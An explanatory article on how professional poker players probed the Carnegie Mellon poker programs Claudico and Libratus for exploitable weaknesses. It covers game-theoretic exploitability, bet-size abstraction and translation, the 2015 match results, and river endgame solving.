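# How professional poker players hunted for weaknesses in the heads-up no-limit programs Claudico and Libratus

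## What is a leak in a heads-up no-limit poker program?

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker in which either player may bet any amount up to all of their remaining chips. For several years it was the main benchmark for programs that must act on incomplete information, since neither player can see the other's cards. Claudico and Libratus, two of the best-known programs, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Claudico lost to four leading professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. Libratus beat a team of four, two of them veterans of the first match, over 120,000 hands in January 2017.

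In both matches the professionals looked for what poker players call leaks, which are recurring errors in a strategy that an opponent who knows of them can exploit for profit. Losing a large pot to a lucky card is not a leak, and neither is an odd-looking play that loses no money on average. Game theory provides a standard of correct play for identifying errors.

### One hand, and the unit of score

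Two players, Ann and Bob, each start a hand with 20,000 chips. Ann has the dealer position, so she puts in a forced bet of 50, the small blind, and Bob puts in 100, the big blind. Each then receives two private cards. Ann gets an ace and a king, and Bob gets a king and a jack.

The first betting round, the preflop, takes place before any shared cards are dealt. Ann acts first. She can fold and give up her 50, call by adding 50 to match Bob, or raise to any whole number of chips from 200 to 20,000. She raises to 300 and Bob calls, which makes the pot 600. Three shared cards, called the flop, are then dealt face up. They are a king, an eight and a three, of mixed suits. Bob acts first from here on. He checks, which means he declines to bet. Ann bets 400 and Bob calls, which makes the pot 1,400. The fourth shared card, the turn, is a five, and both players check. The last card, the river, is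 a two. Bob bets 1,000 and Ann calls.

Nobody has folded, so both players show their cards, and each makes the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five public ones. Both have a pair of kings, but Ann wins because her highest other card is an ace and Bob's is a jack. She takes a pot of 3,400, half of it her own money, for a profit of 1,700. If she had folded to the last bet, she would have lost 700, and Bob would not have had to show his cards.

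Both stacks then go back to 20,000 and Bob becomes the dealer. The reset makes every hand a new sample of the same game, as Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack*, their paper on a rival program from Alberta and Prague.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand, written mbb/g. Ann's 1,700 chips are 17 big blinds, or 17,000 thousandths, but a match average is far smaller because most hands involve few chips and the big wins and losses largely cancel. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's three builders, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* that the professionals won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. That is 9.16 chips a hand, or 0.0916 of a big blind, which is about 92 mbb/g. Moravčík and colleagues report that professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin. A player who folds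 every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of 1,000 on each big blind and 500 on each small blind.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate the theory by hand. In each round, the winner gains one point and the loser loses one. Suppose one player chooses rock too often, playing it half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who has worked out these frequencies can compare how rock, paper and scissors would each score against them.

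| Reply | Wins | Loses | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% (against scissors) | 25% (against paper) | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% (against rock) | 25% (against scissors) | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% (against paper) | 50% (against rock) | −0.25 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who overplays rock is to always play paper. A best response is the strategy that wins the most against one fixed opposing strategy. Overplaying rock is a leak, and against this response it loses a quarter of a point per round on average.

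If the first player chooses at random, with each option equally likely, every reply wins as often as it loses, so even an opponent who knows the strategy can only break even on average. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that this even mixture is the game's only equilibrium. A pair of strategies forms an equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is also guaranteed to earn at least a fixed amount on average, called the value of the game, against any opponent.

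Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Write V for the value of the game, b(s) for the best response to a strategy s, and v(s, b(s)) for what s earns on average against it. Then

exploitability of s = V − v(s, b(s)).

This is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 for the rock-heavy player and zero for the even mixture. Poker needs an adjustment because its two seats are not equal. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) proved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer has the advantage in limit hold'em, the simpler variant with fixed bet sizes. An equilibrium player may therefore lose on average from the worse seat, but is guaranteed not to lose on average over both seats together.

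A perfect equilibrium player thus has no leak, because no counter-strategy can exploit it. But such a player does not try to exploit other people's leaks either. The even mixture only ties against the rock-heavy opponent, and Moravčík and colleagues use nearly the same example to warn against judging a strategy's soundness by its match results. An equilibrium player benefits more from opponents' mistakes in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because many poker mistakes lose chips without any special effort by the opponent. Examples include folding every hand and playing on with a two and a seven of different suits, which *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), the paper on Libratus, gives as the worst starting hand.

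To win more than that, a player has to leave equilibrium, which opens a leak in their own play. A player who switches to always playing paper wins 0.25 points a round from the rock-lover, but loses a point a round once the rock-lover notices and switches to always playing scissors. Brown and Sandholm give this risk as the reason Libratus, to a first approximation, did not try to exploit its opponents.

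### Why a program can only approximate equilibrium

Every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, so a strategy without leaks exists for no-limit hold'em. Nobody can compute it, because the game is too big. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted the game's decision points exactly. A decision point is one combination of a player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. With blinds of 50 and 100 and stacks of 20,000, the game has about 6.4 × 10^161 of them. Solving it with the standard method would take about 10^138 yottabytes of memory, and one yottabyte is 10^24 bytes. Limit hold'em has only about 3.2 × 10^14 decision points, yet Bowling and colleagues needed 200 networked computers and a specially compressed method to come very close to its equilibrium.

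Most of the excess comes from the freedom to bet any whole number of chips. Johanson also counted a version with blinds of 1 and 2 and stacks of 400. The stacks are still 200 big blinds deep, but there are far fewer possible bet sizes, and the count drops to about 1.4 × 10^48. Multiplying every amount by fifty changes little about how a sensible person would play, but it adds more than a hundred zeros to the count.

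A bet of 99 chips and a bet of 101 are nearly the same when the stack is 20,000, so a program doesn't need separate strategies for them. Its builders choose a short list of bet sizes, usually fractions and multiples of the pot, and compute a strategy for a game that allows only those sizes. This list is called the action abstraction. The builders also group similar hands. A flush (five cards of one suit) with a king as its highest card differs little from one with a queen as its highest, so a program can put the two hands in one group and play them identically. This grouping is called the card abstraction. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that the two abstractions together reduce about 10^160 situations to about 10^14.

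Opponents can bet amounts that are not on the list, so the program also needs a rule for responding to those bets. Action translation responds to such an off-tree bet as if it were a nearby size from the list. Rounding 101 to 100 does little harm. But if the list contains 100 and 200 and the opponent bets 150, the right response is probably quite different from the right response to either.

Each of these techniques can produce leaks. Suppose the program groups two hands together and faces a bet that the better hand should call and the worse one should fold. Because it responds the same way with both hands, it will misplay at least one of them every time the situation comes up. Unfinished computation adds further errors. Ganzfried reports that computing Claudico's strategy took several months on 961 processor cores, and that the strategy was still less accurate in the later betting rounds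 than in the early ones because the algorithm had sampled each later situation less often.

Any program built this way is therefore exploitable to some degree, but the degree is hard to measure because an exact best response to a no-limit strategy is infeasible to compute. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead used an algorithm that looks one action ahead and gives a lower bound on exploitability. The programs they tested had finished within a few hundredths of a big blind per hand of one another in competition, but all were far more exploitable than those scores would suggest.

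### Leaks that exist and leaks an opponent can use

An error can sit in a strategy without ever costing its owner anything that a person could detect. Bowling and colleagues worked out where this begins for the limit game. They imagined somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years without a day off, always using the best response and never slipping. That comes to about 61 million hands. A single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result over that lifetime still carries an uncertainty, at 95% confidence, of

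1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand,

or 1 mbb/g. A strategy exploitable for less than this has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead of its perfect enemy at the end of the enemy's life. Bowling and colleagues treat such a strategy as solved for practical purposes, though strictly speaking it has leaks.

No-limit results swing much more widely because a player can win or lose a whole stack in one hand. Eleven professionals each completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack in late 2016, and the margins of error on their raw results ranged from 575 to 1,019 mbb/g. After that many hands, a player could have an edge as large as the professionals' margin over Claudico without it being detectable in the score.

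Players can also look for a leak by watching what the opponent does, without waiting for the score. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes the usual approach in rock-paper-scissors: count the opponent's choices, treat the proportions as the strategy, and respond to that. After 100 rounds with 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors, playing more scissors looks sensible. This takes enough rounds to tell a habit from chance. A fair player throws rock about 33 times in 100, give or take 5, so 50 rocks would stand out, but five rocks in ten rounds, when about three are expected, mean very little. Players also need to count the right thing. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order has even totals but loses every round to anyone who spots the order.

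Leaks are hard to find in poker partly because a particular combination of cards and bets may come up only a handful of times in a thousand hands. Also, under the ordinary rules, a fold ends the hand with the cards still hidden. An observer can count how often an opponent bets big on the river but often cannot see the opponent's cards, so an error in how often a program folds is easier to notice than an error in which hands it bluffs with.

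Once someone has noticed a leak, its value depends on how often they can make it occur. Suppose a program makes a mistake worth 50 big blinds in a situation that arises by chance once in 10,000 hands. The leak costs it only 5 mbb/g. If an opponent can steer the betting so that the situation arises once in 200 hands, the same mistake costs 250 mbb/g, less whatever the opponent loses by steering. Ganzfried points out that Claudico's low-probability errors can add up to a serious liability against humans who know of them and seek them out. Before the 2015 match, the builders had tested Claudico only against other programs, most of which also played fixed strategies and so did not adapt to exploit its errors.

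Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find, because it assumes an opponent who already knows the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with chess. A strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though a beginner could beat only the one that resigns. The paper proposes training a learning algorithm against the program and recording how much training it needs before it starts to win. No such measurement existed for no-limit hold'em in 2015, and the nearest substitute was to have a group of strong players compete against the program for two weeks, with a prize pool.

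## How did the professionals probe Claudico in 2015, and what did they win?

The match took place at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les each played 20,000 hands against Claudico. All four specialised in heads-up no-limit, mostly online, and ranked in the world's top ten, though such rankings are informal. Ganzfried cites a list Polk had posted two months earlier, which put Polk himself first, Kim second and Li third.

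Tuomas Sandholm, the computer science professor who led Claudico's development, called the match "a 50-50 proposition" in the university's announcement, *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015). Polk expected the humans to have an edge but said he did not know what he would be up against.

### Mirrored cards and the prize formula

Each player had two sessions a day, each of 750 to 800 hands, on thirteen days with one rest day. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers dealt the cards in mirrored pairs, with Polk partnered with Les and Kim with Li. In each hand, Claudico held Polk's cards against Les, and Les held the cards Claudico had against Polk. One partner played on the casino floor in front of spectators while the other sat in a closed room, so neither could learn the other's cards.

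Ganzfried gives an example in which a human with two aces wins 5,000 chips from Claudico's two kings, which on its own looks like good play. The human's partner, holding the kings against Claudico's aces, loses 10,000. Together, the results suggest that Claudico played the situation better.

Mirroring removes only some of the luck. The two copies of a hand soon diverge, because the two humans bet differently and Claudico chooses some of its actions at random. If one copy ends in an early fold and the other with all 20,000 chips at stake, the last cards decide a huge pot that has no counterpart in the other copy. Mirroring also reduces luck only in the pair's combined result, not in either player's own score, because when Polk had a run of good cards, Claudico had the same run against Les.

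The chips had no cash value. The casino and Microsoft Research put up $100,000, and each player received at least $10,000 of it. The other $60,000 depended on the scores. If x is a player's profit in chips, m is the lowest profit among the four, and S is the sum of x − m over all four players, then

payment = $10,000 + $60,000 × (x − m) / S.

Ganzfried says the scheme gave each player a financial reason to do their best individually. It gave them no such reason to help each other. The payments depended only on the differences between the four scores, so if the players had all found the same leak and each won another 100,000 chips, nobody's pay would have changed. Someone who kept the leak private would have earned more. The four would also have divided the same $100,000 if they had lost.

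They cooperated anyway, and their comments beforehand suggest why. Polk said with a laugh in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Who's got the upper hand?* (2015) that he wanted to "stand up for humanity". He expected computers to win eventually and hoped to delay that by a few rounds.

### Four results and an argument about the total

The university's closing announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), listed the final scores. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino* reported the payments, which match the formula to within a dollar.

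| Player | Mirrored partner | Chips won | mbb/g | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | Kim | +529,033 | +265 | $44,676 |
| Doug Polk | Les | +213,671 | +107 | $26,734 |
| Dong Kim | Li | +70,491 | +35 | $18,589 |
| Jason Les | Polk | −80,482 | −40 | $10,000 |
| All four | | +732,713 | +92 | |

Because each pair played mirrored hands, the pairs' results are more informative than the individuals'. Li and Kim won 599,524 chips over 40,000 hands, or 150 mbb/g. Polk and Les won 133,189, or 33 mbb/g. Li and Kim therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the professionals' net winnings.

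Carnegie Mellon called the result a statistical tie. Spice and Watts wrote that the professionals' lead was "not quite large enough to attain statistical significance", and Sandholm said that tying such players was a tremendous achievement for Claudico. Ganzfried, who built the program with Sandholm and Noam Brown, called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% confidence level but not at the 95% level.

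These descriptions do not conflict on the numbers. Researchers commonly require 95% confidence before they call a difference real, and the professionals' lead was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If Ganzfried used the usual two-sided test, the 95% margin of error on the 92 mbb/g was between 92 and 109, so the humans' true edge could have been anything from about zero to about 190 mbb/g.

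"Tie" is a poor word for that range. A true edge of zero fits the result no better than an edge of 180 mbb/g, and the most likely value is the 92 they won, well above the 50 that professionals regard as sizable. Failing the test means the match did not rule out equality, which is much weaker than evidence that the two sides were equal.

Sandholm also argued that the lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million in chips bet during the match (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). The arithmetic is right, but the percentage doesn't show whether the edge was real. It depends mostly on how many chips the players put into an average hand, and enough hands could make it nearly certain that an edge of that size was real.

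Polk agreed that the match was fairly close, and other matches between top players support him. Ganzfried notes that Kim had beaten the professional Nick Frame by the equivalent of 139 mbb/g that February, and that Polk had beaten Ben Sulsky by 247 in 2013, each over 15,000 hands. But Polk did not accept that the Claudico match was a tie, and he told the Los Angeles Times, for *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, that he doubted the scientists would have called it one if Claudico had been ahead. Michael Bowling, who had led the Alberta group that solved limit hold'em, called the margin substantial in poker terms. Les conceded to the journalist Pempus that the result was technically not a complete victory.

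The interpretation more favourable to Claudico spread further in scientific circles. *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game*, in Science News, reported a statistical draw. Later that year, Brown and Sandholm (2015) described the program in a conference demonstration, *Claudico*, as the first to play no-limit competitively against the very best humans.

### How the players looked for leaks

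Before the match, the players watched Tartanian7, the program from which Carnegie Mellon had developed Claudico. This was of limited help. Les thought the program had made huge progress in only eight months. Tartanian7 had also competed without the component that recomputed Claudico's strategy on the river during play, and Polk told Ganzfried after the match that the river was the strongest part of Claudico's game.

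Claudico's builders could not have told the professionals much more, because its strategy filled about two terabytes, far more than the team could analyse. Spice and Watts reported that Brown and Ganzfried were often as puzzled by its play as the professionals were.

Several of the usual ways to beat a person did not work on Claudico. Li said he always tries to get into an opponent's head, but couldn't do this with a program that simply follows its algorithms. Claudico did not get rattled after losing a big pot, and its betting was hard to read. Les explained in *Humans Out-Play an AI at Texas Hold 'Em* (2015) that Claudico would do different things with the same hand in a way that was "perfectly balanced and randomized", whereas even the best humans eventually show a pattern.

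That left Claudico's surprising moves as the best starting point. Halfway through the match, Polk told Walters and Watts (2015), for *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, that he wrote down every move he did not expect from Claudico so that he could adjust his strategy. The Los Angeles Times reporter watched him do this when Claudico mixed passive and aggressive actions in a way that made no sense to Polk, who called out to Kim in exasperation, folded, and took note. The same report mentions Claudico risking all its chips with a ten and a five of different suits, a very weak hand.

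A surprising move by Claudico may be a mistake, or it may be a good play that human players have never adopted. The players needed many hands to tell which, and together they played about 6,000 a day. Their sessions ran from 11 in the morning until 10 at night, and on many nights they stayed up several more hours to study the day's hands and look for leaks. Kim told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had made money on its enormous bets, which had looked like some of its worst plays.

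The seating helped the players compare impressions during the day too. On the day the Los Angeles Times described, Polk and Kim played on the casino floor while Les and Li were in a back office. Polk and Kim belonged to different pairs, so they could discuss a hand without giving away mirrored cards.

According to *Humans Out-Play an AI at Texas Hold 'Em*, the players also kept changing their strategy to find particular quirks and then attack them. Li, for instance, began betting unusual amounts, between the sizes Claudico recognized, and Les said this caused the program difficulties. Li finished as the biggest winner, which fits Les's account but doesn't show how much of his profit came from those bets.

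This kind of experimenting is much safer against a program like Claudico than against a person, who may notice the change and exploit it. Claudico did not track what its opponents did, so the players could try a strange line of play for hundreds of hands and keep it if it worked, risking only the chips they lost while testing it. In a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, Les wrote that a player facing a program doesn't have to worry about the impression he makes on it. He described the goal as finding any weak area and exploiting it as much as possible, however ridiculous the strategy looked.

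Claudico changed during the match, but not in response to any player's habits. The Blacklight supercomputer in Pittsburgh kept computing a closer approximation to equilibrium throughout, and partway through the builders removed the program's option to make very large bets on the river. The professionals' notes from the first few days could therefore be out of date by the end of the match.

The public knows about the players' findings mainly from interviews, and the players had a reason to hold some things back, since both sides were already talking about a rematch. When Sandholm invited the four to dinner on the last day, Li joked that Sandholm wanted to find out how to improve the program, and said they could not share much because they might be coming back. Polk was more open. After the match, he and Ganzfried went through the program's log files for two badly played hands, and Polk named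 its handling of unexpected bet sizes as its biggest weakness.

### Did the players win more as they learned?

The professionals' winnings per hand fell during the match, though they might be expected to rise if the players were finding leaks and using them. By late on 30 April, after 42,100 hands, the humans led by 626,892 chips, or 149 mbb/g, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2015). Over the remaining 37,900 hands they added only 105,821 chips, or 28 mbb/g. None of that gain came at the end. Card Player's *Poker Pros Still Crushing Top Poker Bot* reported a lead of 737,244 chips with fewer than 6,000 hands to go, slightly more than the final figure.

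Press reports disagree on the size of the humans' lead. Card Player's *Poker Pros Dominating In Human Vs. Machine Match* gave a lead of 458,902 "through the seventh day", which should also be 30 April. The Post-Gazette's figure includes a hand count, so it is easier to place in the match. Even by the lower figure, the humans won more in the first half than in the second.

The slowdown may be chance. If the margin of error for the whole match is about 100 mbb/g, it is about 140 for each half and about 200 for the difference between them, which is larger than the observed drop of 121. A lead can also grow while the evidence for it weakens, because the expected size of lucky swings grows with the square root of the number of hands. The Post-Gazette reported that statistical significance required a lead of around 600,000 chips. If that was the requirement at the halfway point, it was about 830,000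 after 80,000 hands. The professionals would then have been just above the threshold at halfway and about 100,000 chips below it at the end.

There are other possible causes. Sandholm said at the halfway point that both sides were already playing better than at the start. If so, the players' discoveries and Claudico's extra computing would have had opposite effects on the score. The players were also exhausted. "We all just want to wrap up," Kim said near the end.

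Most of the change in Polk's and Les's scores after the first week could have come from the cards evening out rather than from learning by either side. Polk was 400,368 chips ahead after the first week and finished with little more than half of that, which Crowe attributed to a change in Claudico's strategy. Les was 228,066 behind and recovered almost 150,000. But Polk and Les were mirrored partners, so any luck with the cards that helped one hurt the other. Their combined lead was 172,302 chips after the first week and 133,189 at the end, so as a pair they roughly broke even in the second half.

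## Why did unusual bet sizes make Claudico misplay?

Claudico's builders wrote its list of bet sizes by hand, ranging from a tenth of the pot in some situations to all remaining chips. When a professional bet an amount between two listed sizes, Claudico substituted one of them and played the rest of the hand as if the opponent had bet that amount. Its immediate reply was usually reasonable, but the serious mistakes came later in the hand, when the real pot no longer matched the pot its strategy assumed.

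### The rule for translating a bet

The simplest rule rounds every bet to the nearest listed size, which makes the program easy to exploit. Suppose the pot is 1,000 and the list contains bets of 500 and 1,000. An opponent who has worked out the rule can bet 740 with strong hands and 760 with bluffs. The program treats the 740 as 500 and calls too often, and it treats the 760 as 1,000 and folds too often. To avoid this, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) proposed choosing between the two neighbouring sizes at random in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*.

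Claudico used a later rule of this kind, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which comes from Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*. Let x be the opponent's bet, A the nearest listed size below it and B the nearest above, all as fractions of the pot. The program treats the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

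and as B the rest of the time. Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, where the nearest listed options are a check, which counts as a bet of zero, and a quarter of the pot. So x is 0.2, A is 0 and B is 0.25, and

f(0.2) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6.

Claudico would treat the bet of 100 as a check one time in six and as a bet of 125 the other five times.

The formula comes from simplified poker games small enough to solve exactly. In one, a player holds either a certain winner or a certain loser and makes a single bet, and an opponent who cannot tell which must call or fold. If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff of x pots wins one pot with probability 1 − c and loses x pots with probability c. The bluff breaks even when c = 1/(1 + x), which is also how often the opponent should call in equilibrium.

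The right calling frequency is 83.3% against a bet of a fifth of the pot and 80% against a quarter of the pot. A player always calls a "bet" of zero. Calling every time in one-sixth of cases and 80% of the time in the other five-sixths gives 83.3% overall, the right frequency for the real bet of a fifth of the pot. The formula gives the mixture that produces the right frequency for any x between A and B.

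Ganzfried and Sandholm found that the earlier rules were highly exploitable and that theirs was much less so. But against programs from the 2012 computer poker competition, their rule was only competitive with the earlier ones. Matches between programs were therefore a poor test of these rules, probably because the opposing programs did not look for gaps between bet sizes.

### How one misread bet affects the rest of the hand

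The simplified game ends once the opponent calls or folds, but in hold'em a call before the river leads to another round of betting, and the pot carries over. A rule that produces the right calling frequency for one bet can still leave the program working from the wrong pot size in later rounds.

In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) give an example with a pot of 5,000 and 17,500 chips left in each stack. The program's list of bet sizes allows bets of 5,000 and 17,500, and the opponent bets 10,000. Under the pseudo-harmonic rule, the program has a 40% chance of treating this as a bet of 5,000. Suppose it does so and calls.

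| | Pot after the call | Chips left to each player | Chance of winning needed to call an all-in bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the strategy assumes | 15,000 | 12,500 | 31% |
| What is on the table | 25,000 | 7,500 | 19% |

The last column follows from the others. If the opponent bets everything on the next round, the final pot will be 40,000 in either case. The program's strategy is based on a call of 12,500 chips, but the actual call is only 7,500. The program will therefore fold a hand that wins a quarter of the time, even though calling is worth 2,500 chips more on average than folding.

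A strategy computed for the smaller pot also bluffs too often. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that the program should be more reluctant to bluff when the pot is larger, because its opponent gets much better odds to call.

The two researchers call this the off-tree problem. The tree is a branching diagram of all the betting sequences for which the program has a strategy, and a hand leaves it when someone makes a bet that isn't in the tree. Translation then matches the hand to a nearby branch, where the pot is a different size from the real one.

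Later bets can make the mismatch worse. Suppose the program's strategy in the example now calls for a bet of two-thirds of the pot. In the 15,000 pot the strategy is based on, that bet is 10,000 and leaves 2,500 chips for the river. Two-thirds of the real pot is nearly 16,700, more than twice what the program has left. Either amount would put the program all-in, although its strategy included another decision on the river.

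### Ace-four and king-ten

Ganzfried describes two hands from the match in which this happened. In the first, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit against a pair of nines, and folded before the flop after putting in about half its stack.

It is safest to say that Claudico had put in about half its stack in that hand, because Ganzfried's figures differ slightly. He first says it had put in "over half of our stack", then close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, which would be just under half. He also says Claudico needed to win only around 25% of the time for a call to be profitable. That fits an investment of almost exactly half, because a player with 10,000 already in who calls an all-in bet adds another 10,000 to make a final pot of 40,000.

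Claudico had translated one of the opponent's raises to a smaller size, so the strategy it looked up assumed that Claudico had put in only about 7,000 chips. Calling all-in would then cost 13,000 more and require a 32.5% chance of winning to break even. Ace-four suited wins about 33% of the time against nines, but less often against several other hands an opponent might hold, such as a pair of aces. Folding was therefore reasonable for the assumed pot, but with the real pot, calling was worth roughly 3,000 chips more than folding against the nines.

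Claudico lost more on the second hand. It held a king and a ten, put about three-quarters of its stack into the pot, and then folded to an all-in bet on the turn. It had top pair, meaning one of its cards matched the highest card on the board. It also held the king of diamonds with three diamonds on the board, so one more diamond would give it a flush. The opponent had an ace and a two, with the ace of diamonds, which made for a better flush draw, but Claudico was ahead because it already had a pair.

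Calling would have cost about 5,000 chips for a final pot of 40,000, so a 12.5% chance of winning was enough. The opponent needed one of the eight remaining diamonds or one of the three other aces, out of 44 unseen cards, so Claudico would have won about three times in four unless a straight was also possible. Against that hand, folding cost Claudico about 25,000 chips (250 big blinds) on average compared with calling.

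The cause was a raise on the flop slightly smaller than the smallest raise on Claudico's list for that situation. The nearest listed option below it was a call. The rule gave the call a probability of only about 3%, but the random draw selected it, so Claudico played the rest of the hand as if the pot held far fewer chips than it did.

Ganzfried and Polk went through the log files and agreed that both folds were reasonable for the pot that Claudico's strategy assumed but major mistakes for the real pot. Claudico had looked up a reasonable play for the wrong pot size, so the hands are not evidence of an error in the strategy it had computed for the assumed pot.

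### Why a 3% error matters

Ganzfried calls the outcome of the king-ten hand "unlucky", which is fair for a single hand but misleading for a match. If the players made raises like that in only one hand out of a hundred, 80,000 hands would include 800 such raises and about 24 misreadings. Many of those would do no harm, because the hand would end with little money at stake. But the opponent can easily provoke more of them, because a raise of 480 instead of 500 hardly changes the rest of their own hand.

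The opponent also chooses the odds. Ganzfried does not say what the smallest listed raise was in the king-ten hand, but suppose it was half the pot, and that the pot would be 1,000 after a plain call. The rule then gives these results for smaller raises:

| Raise | Real pot if called | Chance of treating it as a plain call (pot of 1,000) | Chance of treating it as a raise of 500 (pot of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
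| 480 | 1,960 | 3% | 97% |
| 400 | 1,800 | 14% | 86% |
| 300 | 1,600 | 31% | 69% |
| 200 | 1,400 | 50% | 50% |

The program assumes the wrong pot size after each of these raises. After a raise of 480, the assumed pot is nearly always close to the real one, but occasionally it is only about half as large. After a raise of 200, it is always several hundred chips too low or too high. The opponent cannot see the result of the random draw, so they need a plan that profits on average over both outcomes. A large bet later in the hand could work when the assumed pot is too small, because the program then folds hands it should call with.

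In an interview after the match, Polk alluded to how much such rare mistakes cost over time, which helps explain why he considered them Claudico's biggest weakness. He was judging how much an informed opponent could win from them, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they contributed to the professionals' lead.

### Did the players provoke these mistakes on purpose?

Nobody has established that unusual bet sizes made Claudico misplay these two hands. Ganzfried gives neither the dates nor the opponents' names. He identifies the hands by posts in a Two Plus Two poker forum thread about the match, which had 1,609 posts by that September. The king-ten hand is in post 831 and the ace-four hand in post 1,275, which suggests that the king-ten hand was played first.

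The size of the flop raise doesn't show whether the player was testing Claudico, either. Someone testing the lower edge of Claudico's list might well raise slightly less than the smallest listed size. But people also choose such amounts without thinking of the list, and a player who knew the rule and wanted to cause a misreading quickly would have raised even less.

There is better evidence that the players used unlisted bet sizes as a general tactic. Les said Li did this, but did not connect the tactic with either hand. The Los Angeles Times report, from one of the last days, describes strange bet sizes only from Claudico.

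The players could have noticed the weakness without understanding its cause. A fold with three-quarters of the stack already in the pot stands out, and anyone who saw it would want to know which earlier bet had led to it. It was harder to tell at the table that Claudico had the wrong pot size, because the program never displayed the pot it assumed. Ganzfried and Polk could confirm this from the log files, but only after the match.

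### Why a better rule would not have been enough

Ganzfried argues that neither a different translation rule nor a different list of bet sizes would have removed the problem. The list must be short enough for the computation to fit the available time and memory, so it will always have gaps, and the program will sometimes have to treat a bet as a noticeably different size. A better rule can only change how often the program picks each neighbouring size.

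A longer list of bet sizes narrows the gaps between them but greatly increases the number of betting sequences. For example, if a hand involves six decisions and the program considers twice as many bet sizes at each, the number of sequences grows about 64-fold. Choosing the sizes well is also difficult. In their work on translation, Ganzfried and Sandholm found cases in which a program improved when they added a bad bet size to its list and removed an optimal one.

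Some versions of the University of Alberta's program tried to return to a pot size in the tree by betting. If the real pot is 1,800 and the strategy has a branch with a pot of 2,000, the program can bet 100, and a call brings the real pot to 2,000. But Ganzfried considers this approach problematic too, because the program may have to bet when checking is better.

### Solving the river again with the real pot

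Claudico could correct the wrong pot size only on the river. When the last public card came, a component called the endgame solver computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand to replace the stored one.

The solver started with the 1,081 pairs of private cards that are possible once five public cards are on the table. For each pair, it looked up how likely each player would have been to bet as they had so far, assuming both followed the stored strategy. It used these probabilities to estimate which hands each player probably held, leaving out combinations in which both held the same card. It then calculated how often each hand would win against the other player's likely hands, and grouped hands with similar chances of winning.

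The builders had prepared a separate list of river bet sizes for every possible combination of pot and stacks. The solver selected the list that matched the actual pot and stacks and computed an exact equilibrium for this small game. In the earlier example, a program that had assumed a pot of 15,000 would start the river with the correct pot of 25,000.

In one hand that Ganzfried and Sandholm worked through, all this took about seven seconds, most of it spent computing the equilibrium. According to the Los Angeles Times, the professionals were not used to waiting so long for an opponent's decision on the last card.

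Before the match, Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the solver with an earlier version of their program against two of the strongest competitors from 2013. On hands that reached the river, the solver improved the program's results by 87 ± 50 mbb/g against one opponent and 29 ± 25 mbb/g against the other. These gains came from the whole solver, including its finer grouping of hands, so they do not measure the benefit of correcting the pot size alone.

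The solver fixed only part of the off-tree problem, though Ganzfried and Sandholm write that it can fix the problem "completely". It corrected the pot and the stacks, but it still estimated the players' hands from the stored strategy, which covers only listed bets. If Claudico had treated a flop raise as a call, the solver would have started with the hands of an opponent who had called, who tends to hold different cards from one who raises. The program also still had to translate any unlisted bet made on the river, though by then only one round of betting remained.

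The method has a more general weakness, which is why *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as "unsafe". It assumes that the opponent has played the stored strategy up to the river, so its reply may be bad if the opponent has played differently. Ganzfried and Sandholm illustrate the danger with rock-paper-scissors. If the solver assumes that the first player chooses evenly among the three, every reply breaks even, so it may always play rock. An opponent could then win every round with paper. A method with a guarantee against such failures existed, but its developers had told Ganzfried that it performed worse in practice.

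Claudico corrected the pot size only on the river, which Polk rated as the strongest part of its game. The earlier rounds were much harder to recompute during play. On the river no cards are left to come, but after the flop there are 2,352 possible sequences of turn and river cards, each with its own betting. Claudico used an exact method that could handle games of only about 100 million positions.

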